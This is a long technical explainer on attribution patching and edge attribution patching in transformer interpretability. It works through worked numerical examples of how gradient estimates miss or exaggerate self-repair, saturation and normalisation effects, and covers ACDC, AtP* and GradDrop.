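To test the edge from a sender u to a receiver v exactly, a researcher changes only what v receives from u. Everything else that reads u's output gets the clean version. The receiver computes its new output, and later layers recompute as usual. The edge effect is therefore the total effect on the metric of the change that u directly causes in v.

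Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the Taylor expansion to this quantity and call the method edge attribution patching, or EAP:

EAP(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

The first factor is the change in the sender's output between the two runs. The second is the gradient at the receiver's input in the clean run. Every edge into the receiver v shares this gradient, because the receiver's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, and changing one term changes the sum by the same amount. The layer's normalisation acts on this sum afterwards, and the gradient includes its effect.

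In the example with G and H, the component has three outgoing edges:

| Edge | Gradient at the receiver's input | EAP score |
|---|---|---|
| To the output | 1 | −4.00 |
| To G | −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24 | +0.96 |
| To H | −0.2 | +0.80 |

The edge scores sum to −2.24, the component's own score. By the chain rule, a component's edge scores always sum to its own score. The edge to the output carries only the direct path. All the other edges carry linearised indirect effects, and the gradient at G's input includes H's response to G. EAP therefore separates the direct effect from the indirect ones, but it still relies on the linear approximation for every edge into a later component.

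The sender's change, a′ᵤ − aᵤ, comes from a run in which the entire prompt is corrupted. It therefore includes the effects of changes upstream of u, even though the hypothetical patch leaves those upstream components at their clean values. In the IOI circuit, for example, a Duplicate Token head feeds an S-Inhibition head, which feeds a Name Mover. If this chain were the only route, corrupting either link would break it, and each link could receive the full effect as its score. Adding the scores along the chain would then count the same effect more than once. Scores can also be too low. If a backup head is equally quiet on both prompts, its output hardly changes between the runs, so its outgoing edges score close to zero whatever the gradient is.

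Attribution patching on edges requires a multiplication for each pair of sender and receiver, in addition to the two forward passes and one backward pass that are usually counted. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B these multiplications take more compute than preparing the two factors, even if each MLP layer counts as a single component. They take far more if each neuron counts as a separate component.

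Papers name the same effect differently depending on what they treat as the cause. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes EAP as an estimate of the "indirect effect". The effect is indirect because the cause is the change of prompt and the component is an intermediate step. When the cause is the change in the component itself, the same number is the component's total effect.

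### Why KL divergence gives zero everywhere

The choice of metric can make attribution patching fail completely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. As a patching metric, it compares the patched model's predictions with the original model's. It is appealing because it reflects any change in the output, whereas the logit difference depends only on the logits of the two names.

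The divergence is zero in the clean run. This is its minimum, and the gradient at a smooth minimum is zero, so every component and edge gets a score of zero. For example, suppose the original model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and a patch changes both to 0.5. The divergence rises to about 0.19, but the gradient estimate of the rise is 0.

Activation patching doesn't have this problem because it measures the divergence after the patch. Syed and colleagues avoided it for EAP by using metrics designed for each task, such as the logit difference. The gradient is zero because it is taken in the clean run. A gradient of the same divergence taken in the corrupted run, or partway between the two runs, would generally not be zero.

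### Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small

Nanda developed attribution patching in a project at Anthropic and later published an admittedly incomplete write-up. Nanda compared its estimates with activation patching results on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one scatter plot for each kind of activation. The two methods agreed well for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of almost all whole layers. The estimates were good enough to recover the broad outline of the known circuit.

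The gradient estimates were bad for the entire residual stream at a given position and for the output of the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 small seems to serve largely as an extension of the token embedding. Nanda attributes the MLP layer's result to the discrete structure of embeddings. The vocabulary contains about 50,000 tokens, and a point halfway between two token embeddings need not mean anything to the model, so a linear approximation from one to the other is unreliable.

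Attribution patching's errors on the residual stream probably come from normalisation. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides the stream by its length. Suppose the clean stream is (1, 0), the corrupted stream is (0, 1), and the metric is the first coordinate of the output minus the second. Patching the stream takes the metric from 1 to −1, a change of −2, but the gradient estimate is −1. The estimate includes the effect of increasing the second coordinate but misses the effect of removing the first, because slightly shortening a stream that points along one axis doesn't change the normalised output.

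Holding the divisor fixed during the backward pass, as Nanda suggests, would give −2, the right answer. In the toy model, a fixed divisor helps when the old and new streams have the same length, and nearly always when they point more than 60 degrees apart, but it often increases the error at smaller angles. Patching one head usually moves the stream only a little, so Kramár and colleagues expect a fixed divisor to help when patching whole streams but generally not when patching small components. Their analysis is geometric, and they did not test it on a language model.

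Nanda recommended using attribution patching to rank components, then checking the top few with activation patching. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but an important component with a low estimate may never be checked. Nanda also conjectured that the method could help when a head has backups, because the gradient misses their nonlinear response and so would probably still identify the head as important. Nanda acknowledged, though, that the estimate might have the wrong sign.

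### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

The main automatic method for finding circuits in 2023 was ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently removing the edge if patching it changes the metric by less than a threshold. One test was to find the edges that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a number larger than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all of them.

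Instead of this search, EAP scores every edge in the intact model, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI, Greater-Than (the task with years) and Docstring, where a small four-layer model completes the description of a Python function. They treated the circuits that human researchers had already published for these tasks as the correct answers.

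For every possible cut-off they computed the share of the published circuit that a method recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks. On the remaining task, ACDC with KL divergence did better. EAP also had the largest area on average, at a tiny fraction of the cost. (Syed and colleagues describe the number of runs that ACDC needs as exponential in the number of components. Since ACDC tests edges one by one, it should grow roughly with the square.)

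The individual scores on IOI also made sense. Only six edges outside the published circuit had a score beyond ±0.25. Edges from the Name Movers mostly had negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from the heads that suppress the correct name mostly had positive scores. Edges from the Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition heads had scores centred on zero, although the task depends on these heads.

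Syed and colleagues found that the gradient estimates were inaccurate on Docstring, where the small model made it practical to patch every edge. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

That reading is doubtful. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. A slope of 0.531 therefore implies that the estimates and the true effects had almost the same spread. Fitting the line the other way round would give a slope of about 0.51 and suggest that EAP makes effects look half as large. The numbers are evidence of wide scatter rather than a uniform overestimate that dividing by two would correct.

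Some large errors did go in one direction. Syed and colleagues took three outlying edges and moved each one gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off or turned back, so the initial slope overstated the edge's effect. All three edges started at the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which fits Nanda's explanation of the poor estimates for the first MLP layer.

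EAP can find circuits better than ACDC, even though it only poorly approximates the patching that ACDC performs, partly because finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking with the important edges near the top. The methods also differ in more than accuracy, since ACDC tests later edges in a model from which it has already removed others. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits are imperfect, too. Agreement with those circuits is reasonable evidence that EAP is useful for finding circuits, but little evidence of how well it estimates the total effect of a given edge. Syed and colleagues recommend combining the methods. On Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

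### Use in current circuit research

Attribution patching has since become a standard tool. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents it alongside activation patching and path patching, and *MIB* includes versions for components and for edges. Newer studies often use a modified form. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two variants, EAP-IG and RelP, to extract circuits for six tasks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two prompts, and RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. At the finest level, they scored up to 350,208 neurons per model on 1,000 examples of each task, which would be impractical with a separate run for each neuron.

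EAP-IG and RelP often disagreed about which components matter. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56, largely because EAP-IG selected many of the same MLP layers every time. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. If both methods are supposed to estimate the effect of patching a component, at least one of them must rank many components badly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient estimate.

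## When the gradient matches the direct effect, the total effect or neither

Attribution patching uses the slope of the metric at the start of the patch, while activation patching measures the metric after the patch. Two models can therefore have the same direct effect and the same total effect but very different gradient estimates.

### Three responders with the same effects

The following model is only an illustration. A component outputs a single number a, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 after patching. A later component, the responder, adds g(a), so the metric is

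M(a) = a + g(a).

Here are three possible responders. Each adds nothing in the clean run and 0.8 after the patch.

| Responder | g(a) | Direct effect | Total effect | Slope of M at a = 1 | AtP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8(1 − a) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.8(1 − a)² | −1 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Threshold | 1.6 · max(0, 0.5 − a) | −1 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |

The linear responder restores 0.8 for every unit lost, however small the loss. The gradient includes this restoration, so the estimate equals the total effect. The quadratic responder restores only 0.008 if a falls by 0.1, and its slope at the clean point is zero. The threshold responder restores nothing until a has fallen by half. For both the quadratic and threshold responders, the estimate equals the direct effect, which is five times the total effect.

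All three responders contribute nothing in the clean run, so they are silent backups by the usual definition. They differ only partway through the patch. At a = 0.5, the metric is 0.9 with the linear responder, 0.7 with the quadratic one and 0.5 with the threshold one.

The quadratic and threshold responders also differ in whether the second derivative at the clean point reveals the missing compensation. With the quadratic responder, the second derivative of M is 1.6, so the first Taylor term that the gradient estimate omits is ½ × 1.6 × (−1)² = 0.8, which is exactly the missing compensation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the error in real models to this kind of curvature in the later layers. With the threshold responder, the second derivative at the clean point is zero, so adding the second-order term would not change the estimate.

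For a small enough patch, the estimate approximates the total effect whichever responder is present. With the quadratic responder, moving a from 1 to 0.9 has a total effect of −0.092, and the estimate is −0.1. The direct effect is also −0.1, close to the total effect because the responder hardly compensates for such a small change. With the linear responder, the same patch has a direct effect of −0.1, but the total effect and the estimate are both −0.02.

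### Starting from the corrupted side

The patch can also run in the other direction, from a = 0 to a = 1, with the gradient taken at a = 0. If the responder is held at 0.8, the direct effect is +1. If it is free to change, it falls back to zero and the total effect is +0.2. With the threshold responder, the slope at a = 0 is 1 − 1.6, so attribution patching gives an estimate of −0.6. This matches neither effect and has the wrong sign, so restoring the component appears harmful when it actually helps.

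The quadratic responder also gives −0.6 from this side, while the linear one gives the correct +0.2. The −0.6 estimates have the wrong sign because, near a = 0, the quadratic and threshold responders fall by 1.6 for each unit increase in a, which outweighs the direct path. With a weaker backup, such as 0.8 · max(0, 0.5 − a), the estimate would be +0.2, which has the right sign but is smaller than the true effect of +0.6.

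A real denoising experiment corrupts the whole prompt, not just one component. If the corrupted IOI prompt swaps the names, the Name Movers copy "John" about as strongly as they copied "Mary", and the backups have no obvious reason to be more active than before. The illustration applies better to corruptions that weaken the original component, so that its backup is already active when the gradient is taken.

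Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching performed notably worse on IOI in Pythia-12B with denoising than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Their corrupted prompts use a third person as the giver, so the model has no repeated name to rule out. The lack of repetition may weaken the Name Movers and leave some backups active, but this is only a conjecture.

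### Normalisation can exaggerate the compensation

The final normalisation responds to even the smallest change in the residual stream, so its slope is not zero, but the gradient estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the stream is the vector (6, 8), which has length 10, and the metric is the first coordinate divided by the length, so it starts at 0.6. A patch subtracts 3 from the first coordinate, leaving (3, 8), which has length 8.54.

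- With the length held at 10, the metric falls by 3/10, so the direct effect is −0.30.
- With the new length, the metric is 3/8.54 = 0.351, so the total effect is −0.249.
- The slope of the metric at (6, 8) is 8²/10³ = 0.064, so the gradient estimate is −3 × 0.064 = −0.192.

The true compensation is 0.051, but the gradient estimate implies 0.108, about twice as much. Attribution patching therefore understates the component's importance, whether measured by direct or total effect.

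Rescaling is strongest at the start of the patch. Removing the first unit shortens the vector by 0.57, the second by 0.49 and the third by 0.40, because a smaller coordinate contributes less to the length. The metric that the rescaling multiplies also shrinks. A gradient estimate applies the initial rate to the whole patch, so it misses this slowdown.

Running the patch backwards, from (3, 8) to (6, 8), reverses the error. The gradient estimate is +0.308, which is larger than the total effect of +0.249 but smaller than the direct effect of +0.351, calculated with the length held at 8.54. The estimate therefore includes less than half of the compensation.

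The error also depends on what else the component writes. Suppose that removing it subtracts 1 from the first coordinate of (6, 8) and 6 from the second, leaving (5, 2). The direct effect is −0.10, but the vector becomes so much shorter that the metric rises by 0.328. The gradient estimate is +0.224, which has the right sign but understates the rise. Rushing and Nanda observed a similar reversal in a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. On some tokens, setting the head's output to zero raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because no component came after the head.

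### When the estimate follows each effect

A single ratio describes all of these cases. Let s be the indirect effect that the gradient predicts, divided by the true indirect effect. Then

AtP estimate = direct effect + s × indirect effect.

The linear responder has s = 1. The quadratic and threshold responders have s = 0 from the clean side and s = 2 from the corrupted side. In the first normalisation example, s is 0.108/0.051, or about 2.1. The formula is exact when the direct path is linear, as it is for a logit difference with the divisor σ held fixed. When the metric is log probability, the softmax makes the direct path nonlinear, which adds more error.

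| Value of s | When compensation offsets part of the direct effect, the estimate is | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Larger than the direct effect | Later components at first add to the damage, then repair it |
| 0 | Equal to the direct effect | The response is flat at the starting point |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between the direct and total effects | The response speeds up during the patch |
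| 1 | Equal to the total effect | The response is linear, or errors in several responses offset each other |
| Above 1 | Smaller than the total effect, or of the wrong sign | The response slows down, reaches a limit or is already active in the starting run |

How much s matters in practice depends on the amount of compensation. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that activation patching can usually still detect a head that has backups, because restoring 70% of a large effect leaves 30%. If the gradient captured none of that repair (s = 0), attribution patching would overstate the total effect by a factor of 3.3. The sign flips whenever the predicted repair exceeds the direct effect, so if the gradient doubled the repair (s = 2), the estimate would be −1 + 1.4 = +0.4 for a component whose true total effect is −0.3.

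An estimate can also equal the total effect even though it is wrong about every responder. Take the illustrative component again, with a going from 1 to 0, and give it two responders:

- An eraser contributes −0.8 · max(0, a − 0.5). It subtracts 0.4 in the clean run and has nothing left to release once a falls below 0.5.
- A backup contributes 0.8 · max(0, 0.5 − a). It is silent until a falls below 0.5 and then rises to 0.4.

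The component's direct effect is −1, and the eraser and the backup each contribute 0.4 of repair, so the total effect is −1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = −0.2. The slopes at the clean point give 0.8 of repair for the eraser and none for the backup, so the gradient estimate is −1 + 0.8 + 0 = −0.2. Because the two totals match, a researcher who checked only the component's total effect would not notice that the gradient assigns all of the repair to the eraser.

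The example matters because real repair often mixes several mechanisms, including some that can compensate only up to a limit. When attribution patching and activation patching agree closely on a head, that is good evidence about the head's total effect but weaker evidence about which later components respond to the head.

### Does attribution patching ignore compensation?

The threshold case shows that attribution patching ignores compensation altogether only if four premises hold, and they hold to different degrees.

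1. *The gradient comes from a run in which nobody has disturbed the component.* This is true. It is also why the gradient cannot include a response that begins only after a large disturbance.

2. *Compensating components are inactive in that run.* This is true of some backups but false of erasure neurons, copy-suppressing heads and the final normalisation, which are all at work in an ordinary run. Even the eight documented backup heads in the IOI circuit are not completely silent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that together they add 0.57 logits to the correct name's lead in the intact model. Being inactive is not enough for a response to escape the gradient anyway. The linear responder contributes nothing at a = 1, but the gradient includes all of its compensation because its slope is not zero.

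3. *The gradient therefore contains only the direct path.* This is false. The backward pass goes through every later layer and adds up all the indirect paths. A path drops out only if some step along it has a slope of zero.

4. *The estimate therefore overstates the component's total effect.* This holds when the gradient misses repair and the rest of the estimate is accurate. It fails in the first normalisation example, where the estimate is too small. It can also fail when the indirect effect is not repair at all. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives the example of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on IOI, which ranks seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The gradient underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The paper classes it as a Duplicate Token head, so its influence should reach the output through later heads. A weak slope along that route hides the head's contribution,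 not compensation for it.

Attribution patching does miss some compensation, because it leaves out any that has zero slope in the starting run and any change in the rate of compensation during the patch. How much this matters depends on which kinds of responder are common. If most behave like the near-linear ones that Ahmad and colleagues measured, the estimate should usually be close to the total effect.

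*Conditional Co-Ablation* raises the opposite concern, that scores computed in the intact model can underestimate a primary component, such as a Name Mover, because a backup compensates for its loss. This is true of scores based on removing the component, which measure the total effect. For attribution patching, it depends on how the backup responds. If the backup has zero slope, the gradient gives the primary component its full direct effect. If the backup responds linearly, the estimate is small, but so is the total effect it is supposed to measure.

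The backup heads in that study did respond more as the experimenters removed more Name Movers. Removing all three raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the model's lead for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. But removing whole heads is a coarse test, and a steady rise from one removed head to three doesn't show how the response to removing the first head begins.

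### Compensation in edge scores

Edge attribution patching separates the direct path from the indirect ones, which makes it easier to locate an error. In the illustrative model, the patched component has one edge to the output and another to the responder:

| Edge | True effect | EAP score, linear responder | EAP score, threshold responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the output | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| To the responder | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

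With the linear responder, both edge scores are large, although the component's own score is only −0.2. Ranking edges by absolute score can therefore keep a component that a ranking of components would discard. Kramár and colleagues leave their correction for cancellation out of the edge version of their method, partly because the edge scores can already reveal the paths that cancel.

With the threshold responder, the edge that carries all of the repair scores zero. The gradient at the responder's input is the slope of the metric with respect to the responder's output, which is 1, times the slope of that output with respect to the input, which is 0 in the clean run. Syed and colleagues use the same gradient for every edge into a given input, so all the other edges into that input would also score zero, including any that supply information the backup will need once it becomes active.

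In a real attention head, the gradient can be small for two reasons. A quiet backup head attends only weakly to the name it would copy. Its value input at that position has a small gradient because the head multiplies the value by the small attention weight. Its query and key inputs have small gradients because the softmax is nearly flat when the weight is close to zero.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a scale for this flat region. An attention weight α becomes large only once its pre-softmax score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of about 4.6, which brings the weight to about 0.5 if the other scores stay fixed. The slope at the starting point is 0.01 × 0.99, so a linear estimate predicts a weight of about 0.056.

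A near-zero gradient is wrong only if the patch activates the backup. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a learned intervention could shift attention scores far enough to do this, but an ordinary swap of a whole internal state did not. Freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the swap's effect. If a patch barely changes a quiet head's attention, a near-zero score for the edge into that head may be accurate. These experiments did not involve Name Movers and their backups, though, and those backups clearly respond when researchers remove the heads they replace.

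Edges that leave a backup have another problem. EAP takes the backup's change in output from the corrupted run, where the names the backup reads also differ. A single patch elsewhere leaves those names unchanged, so it can move the backup's output in the opposite direction from the corrupted run.

Measurements from *Conditional Co-Ablation* show how large the discrepancy could be. Removing the Name Movers raised the eight backup heads' combined support for the correct name from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, an increase of 1.11. Suppose that on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, these heads support "John" exactly as much as they supported "Mary" on the clean one. Their contribution to the difference between "Mary" and "John" would then go from +0.57 to −0.57, a change of −1.14. Their edges to the output would receive a negative total score, like those of any head that supports the right answer,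 even though their support increases when the Name Movers are removed.

The score of −1.14 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of corrupting the backup heads themselves, but not of how those heads respond to a patch elsewhere. Adding it to a Name Mover's direct effect would be wrong because it would count the backups as making the damage worse.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and a completely irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed from the intact model, so no score that uses only this information can tell them apart. In the illustrative model, for example, the threshold responder at a = 1 looks the same as a component that always outputs zero.

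The documented IOI backups are not perfectly dormant, so gradient scores do slightly better than chance at finding them. The authors gave gradient scores the same ranking test as ablation scores, in which chance would put a backup above another head 50% of the time:

| Score used for the ranking | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 65.0% |
| EAP-IG in the intact model | 58.1% |
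| Gradient score after removing the Name Movers | 76.7% |
| Change in a gradient score between the two states | 93.8% |

The last score almost equals the best result from removing each head in both states, so gradients can detect these backups very well. But attribution patching takes its gradient only in the intact model, before the backups have taken over. Computing the gradient in both states helps only if the researcher already knows which components to remove. The ranking measures whether a score can find backups, and a score that can't may still accurately estimate the total effect of a Name Mover.

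### The missing comparison with measured self-repair

The most direct test would be to plot each head's attribution patching error against its measured self-repair. A limited search found no such experiment, though several studies report some of the data it would need.

Rushing and Nanda plotted each head's direct effect against the change in the logit after ablation. Their plots show how much repair occurs, but don't include a gradient estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares gradient estimates with activation patching and relates the error to curvature in later layers, but its main experiments don't compare the error with the direct effect or with self-repair. Large curvature could come from a backup, a saturating response or a nonlinear route unrelated to repair.

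Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well attribution patching ranks components, not how closely each estimate matches the size of the true effect. They also didn't assess how often the method gives a high score to an unimportant component, since a researcher can correct such mistakes by patching the top candidates. Missed compensation would cause this kind of mistake, because a head with a large direct effect and almost complete repair would score highly despite having a small total effect. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often this happens.

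*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching estimates in Llama-3.1-70B with the effects measured by patching one head at a time, replacing the head's output on corrupted prompts with its average output on clean ones. The estimates and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation was 0.60.

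The high correlation shows that attribution patching worked well for selecting the heads with the largest effects on that task. It doesn't rule out missed compensation, because the correlation would still be perfect if the gradient overstated every effect by a factor of five. A few heads with very large effects can also dominate the correlation. Strongly compensated heads have small total effects, so many of them would fall among the heads where the two rankings agree least. Determining whether missed repair explains the disagreement would require direct effects for the same heads.

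The experiment would take little compute in a small model. Patching each head of GPT-2 small at all positions takes 144 runs per prompt pair, and the direct effects and gradient estimates add little to that. For heads whose direct effect is partly repaired, the error (the AtP estimate minus the total effect) equals (s − 1) × self-repair. If the gradient misses all the repair, plotting the error against self-repair should give a line with a slope of −1. If the responses are linear, the error should be close to zero however much repair there is.

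The total effect is subtracted in the error and added in self-repair, so differences in the total effect could make the plot slope downward even if the gradient estimates were unrelated to repair. A better test would be to patch one head, record how much each later component's contribution changes, and compare that change with the gradient's prediction for the same component. This would also reveal cases like the eraser and the backup, where two wrong predictions add up to the right total.

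## AtP*: recomputing attention and separating effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues were the first to systematically study how attribution patching fails, and they evaluated it as a way of ranking components. Patching the top candidates exposes overestimates but not underestimates, so they looked for false negatives (components with a large total effect but a small estimate). They found two common causes, saturation in the attention softmax and cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Their improved method, AtP*, has a correction for each.

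### Saturated attention

When a patch changes only one key, the attention weight on that position is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.999 on one position in the clean run, and the corrupted key lowers the score there by 10. The slope at the clean point is 0.999 × 0.001, so a linear estimate gives a new weight of 0.989, but the actual weight is 0.043.

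If moving all the attention away from this position lowers the metric by 3, the true effect of the patch is about −2.9, but attribution patching estimates it as −0.03. The quiet backup heads from the previous section are at the other end of the same curve.

Saturation seems to be common. Kramár and colleagues compared true and estimated ranks for the queries, keys, values and outputs of every head in Pythia-12B on a factual prompt. Many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys, and patching them often changed the attention weights a lot.

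### The query-key fix

The correction computes the softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for what comes after it. For a query, it works like this:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and use the backward pass to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the head would have after the patch.
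4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by its gradient and add up.

In a formula, with k running over the positions the head can attend to:

estimate = Σₖ (patched weightₖ − clean weightₖ) · ∂F/∂weightₖ

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so with the values fixed it is linear in the attention weights. The estimate is therefore exact for the change in the head's output, and any remaining error comes from later layers.

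Keys are harder, because each key affects the attention weights of every query from its position onwards. On a prompt of T tokens, recomputing a full softmax for each pair of key and query takes a number of operations that grows with T³. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. Take weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raise the first score enough to triple its odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. Its weight becomes 0.75, and the other two shrink by half, to 0.15 and 0.10. The method therefore needs only one number per pair of key and query, and the number of operations grows with T². Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

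The authors propose a similar fix for MLP neurons when estimating the effects of edges. They estimate the change in each neuron's input linearly, then recompute its output using the actual nonlinearity.

The query-key fix corrects only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If patching a head changes the attention of a later head, the estimate still treats the later head's softmax as linear. A silent backup is one such later head, so the fix doesn't help the gradient detect it.

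*When Attribution Patching Lies* makes this a general criticism, arguing that AtP* corrects the nonlinearity next to the patched component while most of the error arises in later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The point about later layers is sound, but the measurement doesn't test the query-key fix, which doesn't rely on the curvature of an activation function. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) objects that when several positions carry the same information, even exact patching of one attention score shows little effect, so recomputing the softmax can't reveal that score's importance.

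### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Cancellation can make an estimate far too small even if the gradient estimate for each path is nearly correct. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −4 and an indirect effect of +3.68, for a total of −0.32. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 8% too high for the indirect effect, at about +3.97, the estimated total is about −0.03, roughly a tenth of the true value.

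Other errors in the indirect effect do less harm to a ranking. If the gradient understated it by 8%, the estimate would be −0.61, which is too large but leads to at most one unnecessary run. If the gradient overstated it by 17%, the estimate would be +0.31, which has the wrong sign, but a ranking by absolute value would still put the component in the right place. The estimate falls below a tenth of the true effect only if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by between about 7.8% and 9.6%. This is unlikely for any one component, but a search over millions of neurons gives it many chances to happen.

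Self-repair can lead to this kind of cancellation because a heavily compensated component has two large effects of opposite sign. The false negative also requires the gradient to overstate the compensation. A silent backup therefore doesn't cause one, because the gradient misses its compensation.

### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' correction for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that layer at its clean output. The pass gives a new estimate for every component. GradDrop then combines the absolute values of these estimates. For a model with L layers,

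score(n) = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |AtP_ℓ(n)|

where AtP_ℓ(n) is the estimate for component n with layer ℓ dropped. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

In the earlier sum over paths, each pass drops one layer ℓ, which deletes every path through ℓ and leaves the other paths unchanged. Suppose two later layers, G and H, respond to the component with a total effect of −0.32. The gradient predicts that G will restore 3.96 of the 4 units lost, but G's response weakens and it restores only 3.6. The gradient correctly predicts that H will offset a fifth of whatever remains. In the gradient estimate, the four paths contribute −4.000 (direct), +3.960 (through G), +0.800 (through H) and −0.792 (through G, then H).

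| Layer dropped | Paths that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary AtP) | All four | −0.032 |
| G | Direct, through H | −3.200 |
| H | Direct, through G | −0.040 |
| The component's own layer | None | 0 |

Dropping G exposes most of the direct effect. If the model had only these three layers, the score would be (3.2 + 0.04 + 0)/2 = 1.62, about five times the true total effect.

In a deeper model the correction is weaker. Suppose the model has 36 layers and the other 33 have nothing to do with this component. Each of those 33 passes repeats the ordinary estimate of −0.032, and the score is

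(33 × 0.032 + 3.2 + 0.04)/35 ≈ 0.12.

That is almost four times the ordinary estimate but still less than half of the true effect.

A path through k later layers remains in L − 1 − k of the passes, and the direct path remains in all L − 1 passes that count. If every pass gives an estimate with the same sign, the score equals the ordinary sum over paths with each term multiplied by (L − 1 − k)/(L − 1). With 36 layers, the direct path keeps its full weight and a path through one later layer keeps 34/35 of its weight. For most components this hardly changes the score. But when two terms of about 4 in size nearly cancel, reducing one of them by a 35th changes the sum by about 0.11, which is much larger than the ordinary sum.

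GradDrop therefore moves the score slightly from the total effect towards the direct effect, which partly restores the scores of components that later layers compensate for. If a single later layer completely and linearly cancels a direct effect of −4, the total effect is zero. Ordinary attribution patching correctly gives zero, but GradDrop gives 4/35, or about 0.11. This is an error if the target is the total effect, but Kramár and colleagues mention the shift as a partial remedy for the low importance that activation patching assigns to compensated components. GradDrop makes no difference for a silent backup with a gradient of zero, because there is no indirect term to drop.

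If the passes disagree in sign, taking absolute values first stops them from cancelling in the average, but the score then has no sign.

The authors also wanted GradDrop to leave the scores of ordinary components mostly unchanged. If only a few later layers matter to a component's effect, the passes that drop the other layers reproduce the ordinary estimate, so the score can't fall far below it. With 36 layers of which 5 matter, the score is at least 30/35, or 86%, of the ordinary estimate. They argue that the score is also unlikely to exceed three times the ordinary estimate unless the paths cancel heavily. Their argument that GradDrop raises the score of a component whose effects cancel is less rigorous. It assumes that the sum of the absolute changes from dropping each layer in turn is not much smaller than the indirect effect that the gradient predicts. They show that this holds when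 every indirect path goes through a single later layer. They consider it likely in general but don't prove it, and rely on experiments instead.

GradDrop needs L backward passes for each prompt pair, but reusing intermediate results reduces the compute to that of (L + 1)/2 passes. For 36 layers, this is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes.

### Tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They ran separate tests for MLP neurons and for the parts of attention heads. Three tests used a single prompt pair:

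| Test | Clean prompt | Target | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | "City: Barcelona Country:" | "Spain" | "City: Beijing Country:" |
| IOI | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" | "Jessica" | The same, but with "Ashley" as the giver |
| Random text | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" | "think" | "also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when" |

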